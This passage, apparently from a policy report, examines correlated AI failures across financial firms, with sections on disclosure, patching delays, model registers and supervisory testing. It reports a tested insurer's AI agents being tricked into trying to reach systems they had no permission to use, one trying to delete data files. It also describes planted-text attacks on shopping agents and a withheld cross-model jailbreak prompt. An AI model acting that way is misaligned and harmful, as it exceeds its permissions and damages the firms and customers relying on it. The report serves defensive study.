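The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis, asked its members in early 2025 how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how widely firms use AI, but few collected any on whether AI makes markets move together. The board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports "little empirical evidence that AI-driven market correlations affect market outcomes". It also reports that direct measures, such as stress test results, don't exist yet. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because hardly any authorities could have detected such an effect.

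The same document cites one relevant measurement, from a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that many traders rely on one product at the same time. But the finding is little help in predicting the effects of an exploit, which would push all of those traders towards the same bad trade instead of just removing the help they rely on.

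The Financial Stability Board suggests counting how many financial firms use each popular pre-trained model. That would be far better than the public evidence on who builds on which models, provided the count also recorded what each firm uses the model for. Sixty banks that summarise emails with one model may matter less than six that let it approve payments. Even a perfect count would measure only how many firms are exposed, so finding out how often they fail together would still take tests like those described in earlier sections. Market data may not show this either, because, as the Board warns, citing the IMF, it is difficult to establish what causes prices to move together.

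The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation from June, states the risk more firmly, though still as a possibility. It says that relying on common models, data or infrastructure "can lead to correlated behaviours across financial institutions", which could make a crisis worse. The final version followed on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it includes a case in which a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be tricked into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One tried to delete data files. The case involves only one company and doesn't show whether the same trick would have worked on its competitors' agents.

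Supervisors' strongest recent warnings concern attackers who use AI to break into ordinary software, rather than flaws in shared foundation models. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* quotes the Bank of England, which in July 2026 saw "a significant increase" in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, also cautioned ministers about the most advanced models. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes Bailey's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". A foundation model could be one of those dependencies, but so could a cloud provider or a payment system.

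### Agents that fail together inside one firm

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote with support from the Australian government, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It treats conformity bias, where agents reinforce one another's errors, as a separate problem.

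An error that one agent picks up from another can look identical from outside to an error caused by a flaw they share, but the two need different remedies. Suppose a shop has one agent that buys headphones and another that checks the orders. If the checker approves a bad order because the buyer sounded confident, hiding the buyer's reasoning from it should help. If both agents run on the same model and both fall for a sentence calling the headphones a best-seller, hiding the reasoning doesn't help, because the checker would have made the same mistake alone.

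The Gradient Institute's account covers only agents that one organisation controls, and explicitly excludes competitive markets. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing the agents to take more actions that could cause harm. Shop A can test its own buyer and checker agents this way but not shop B's agent, so competitors would learn about a common weakness only if they cooperated or if an outsider tested all their agents.

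### Who hears about a flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that the wholesaler's sentence makes fifty shops overpay, and that all fifty use the same hosted model. The researcher has reason to tell both the developer and the shops. Only the developer can change the model, but that may take weeks, while each shop can add a spending cap the same afternoon.

The reason to tell only the developer is to limit the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the finding, telling the developer alone carries a 1% risk, and telling all fifty shops as well raises it to about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵¹). A sensible compromise is to tell the developer first and the shops once they can act on it. If attackers already know, secrecy protects nobody and the shops should hear at once.

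Shared flaws are harder to disclose and repair when firms run their own downloaded copies of a model's weights. The original developer can't repair those copies, so the firms need to know about the flaw, but a researcher who finds it may not know which firms use the model. Before users spotted references to Kimi in Cursor's Composer 2, someone who found a flaw in Kimi would have had no reason to warn Cursor.

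Disclosure and repair are even harder when a flaw affects models from several developers. In September 2025 an independent researcher found a single prompt that got harmful answers from several companies' models without being adjusted for each one. The researcher withheld the prompt and tried to tell all the affected developers. Some had an established way to report flaws and others had none, and overlapping restrictions on the existing reporting channels made coordination hard. Some developers fixed the problem, while others kept releasing new models that had it.

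The conflict over restrictions arises because companies usually want anyone who reports a security flaw to stay quiet until they have a fix. That is reasonable when only one company has the flaw, but when six share it, a promise of silence to the first can prevent the reporter from warning the other five. The researcher proposed a central body that would pass reports to every affected developer. It would be a target for spies and thieves and would need strong security, but it seems better than leaving one person to negotiate with every company separately.

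### How long a repair takes

The same case suggests how repairs reach users, but not exactly when. xAI's Grok 4 was among the easiest models to beat in autumn 2025. In a later test, the prompt worked on only about a tenth of requests to a model with the same name. xAI hasn't confirmed what it changed, but this is what we would expect if it had improved the filters around a hosted model, which would have protected customers without them doing anything.

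A developer can also remove a flaw by withdrawing the affected model. The prompt worked on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but never on three newer Claude models. Anthropic has since retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is no longer available through Anthropic's service.

Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights in that way. With extended reasoning switched off, the prompt worked on nearly every request to Kimi K2.5 but only about a fifth of requests to its successor, K3. Products already built on K2.5, such as Cursor's Composer 2.5, don't get that improvement. The researcher didn't test Composer, which may have lost the weakness during Cursor's own training. To benefit from K3's improvement, Cursor would have to move to a newer base and repeat its own extensive training. It might prefer to train against the flaw directly or block it in the scaffold. Newer versions don't always fix the flaw,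 since the prompt worked about as well on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the older V3.2.

An invented example shows what the six-month patching delays seen with ordinary software would do to a market of 100 firms that share a flawed model. Seventy use the hosted version and accept updates automatically. The other thirty run their own copies. The developer takes 30 days to produce a fix, and the thirty firms then install it at a constant rate that reaches 90% of them after another 180 days:

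| Days since discovery | Firms still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 100 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 84 | 15 |
| 210 | 3 |

Exposure can be measured in firm-days, counting one for each day that a firm remains vulnerable. The seventy hosted firms account for 70 × 30 = 2,100 firm-days. The other thirty account for 900 before the fix and about 2,350 after it, since the average wait at that rate is 180 / ln 10 ≈ 78 days. The firms with their own copies make up 30% of the market but about 61% of the exposure. Customers who keep an old hosted version would also belong in the slow group, for as long as the developer lets them keep it.

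They may have good reasons to insist. The Financial Stability Board notes that a new version can make a system perform worse and that returning to the old one may be difficult or impossible. In the mock shop described earlier, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed which products it bought. A hasty repair to a hosted model could therefore cause problems for every customer at once. In June 2026, the Board warned more generally that rushed or careless patching could add to the trouble, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026).

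A contract that requires notice before any change also delays security fixes. If shop B demands 30 days to test each new version, it stays exposed for those 30 days to any flaw the new version repairs. An exception for urgent security fixes would mostly solve this, as long as the shop could still return to the old version if the new one failed.

### Telling customers and supervisors which model is inside

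Most other remedies work poorly unless firms know which models their systems use. A bank may buy a fraud detector from one company and a customer service agent from another, and find out only after an attack that both use the same model. The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may replace the underlying model without adequate notice. It recommends that firms keep registers of their AI suppliers, ask for standard descriptions of each system, and write contracts that require notice of changes. If a supplier won't give enough information, the firm can test the system more, restrict it to less important work, or choose another supplier.

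The usual objections are that disclosing which model a firm uses reveals commercial secrets and helps attackers choose a model to practise on. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because attackers can often identify a model from its behaviour or try an attack on all the popular ones. A confidential register would largely answer both objections. Supervisors could count how many banks depend on each model, and a researcher's warning could reach the affected firms, without making public who uses which model. However, the register would itself be a valuable target for hackers.

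According to the Financial Stability Board, some jurisdictions already legally require developers to give firms that deploy their models information on the models' limits, data and security. The Board's document doesn't suggest that these duties include telling a supervisor how many competitors use the same version. Its recommendations are voluntary, and the industry wants them to stay voluntary. Parent (2026), writing for the Global Financial Markets Association, argues against turning the document's practices and case studies into prescriptive rules.

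Her argument is strong for small firms and low-risk uses, where detailed rules could cost more than the harm they prevent. It is weaker when applied to a basic register, because no single bank can see how many others have chosen the same model.

### Using more than one supplier

The Financial Stability Board recommends that firms prepare an exit plan for important uses of outside AI, such as a second supplier or a way to do the work by hand. A standby supplier helps only after somebody notices the flaw, so a firm whose model is paying too much will keep overpaying until then. If eighty banks that share a model also name the same standby supplier, a flaw in that model could send all eighty to the standby on the same day.

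A firm can instead require two models to agree before it acts. Suppose shop A buys only when its own agent and one like shop B's both approve. In the earlier table of 200 sentences, each agent was fooled by 20%, and 12% fooled both. Requiring agreement would cut successful attacks from 20% to 12%, at about twice the running cost. If the two agents had failed independently, it would have cut them to 4%.

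Buying a second model from a different company doesn't guarantee that it will fail independently of the first. The trading study found no significant link between sharing a provider and correlated behaviour, though its sample was too small to rule out a modest one. The firm needs to test whether the same attacks work on both models. It could also switch among models at random to make attacks harder to rehearse, but the weakest model would still make some decisions. A rule that forced firms to use less accurate or less secure models just for variety could easily do more harm than good.

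### Sharing reports of incidents

When shop A discovers that a listing fooled its agent, shop B would want to know the same day. The Financial Stability Board wants financial firms to share reports of incidents, near misses and unusual behaviour through secure industry groups. It also has a standard format for reporting cyber incidents, which authorities could extend to cases involving AI, and it suggests counting incidents at outside AI suppliers.

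When firms share reports of attacks, a rare discovery can help many of them. If twenty firms each have an independent 5% chance of noticing an attack, the chance that at least one notices is 64%. But if they all use the same model to look for attacks, they may all miss the same one, and the chance that any firm notices could be as low as 5%, however many firms there are. Reports from firms that use different models or people to look for attacks are therefore more useful.

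A useful report would include the model version, the scaffold's settings and the exact text that the agent read. Without these, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in a shared model or in one company's software. Because the same details make up a working exploit, the full report should go only to the developer and a few trusted investigators, while other firms get a description and a temporary defence. Firms may fear that a report will embarrass them or lead to a lawsuit, so a purely voluntary system will probably miss many of the worst cases. The Financial Stability Board notes that some AI suppliers already have a legal duty to report incidents.

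### Testing many firms at once

Members of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee have called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable, but described broader work in her reply. The Bank is working through scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. It is also working with foreign counterparts to study simulations in which trading agents might herd.

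An industry library of test scenarios in the UK now includes an attacker who uses AI agents to get past a bank's controls, create staff accounts and steal data. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of officials and outside experts, has discussed how shared technology could "create common points of failure across firms" (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Exercises based on the library's scenarios can show whether firms know whom to call and how to keep working, but not necessarily whether one planted text would mislead many firms' agents.

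A supervisor could find this out by sending the same harmless test texts to many firms' agents and recording which agents followed them. This would give the authorities a figure they lack, the correlation between failures. The firms would have to cooperate, and the supervisor should publish only totals because an attacker could use the detailed results to choose targets. A good result would also soon be out of date, because a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

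The UK already has a regime that could bring large AI suppliers into such tests. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which lets regulators oversee its services to financial firms. In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published the rules for designated suppliers and explained how they would oversee them. The regime covers risks from "a failure in, or disruption to" those services. That clearly includes an outage, but it is less clear whether it includes a model that answers every request on time and gives the same exploitable answer to every bank. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had designated none.
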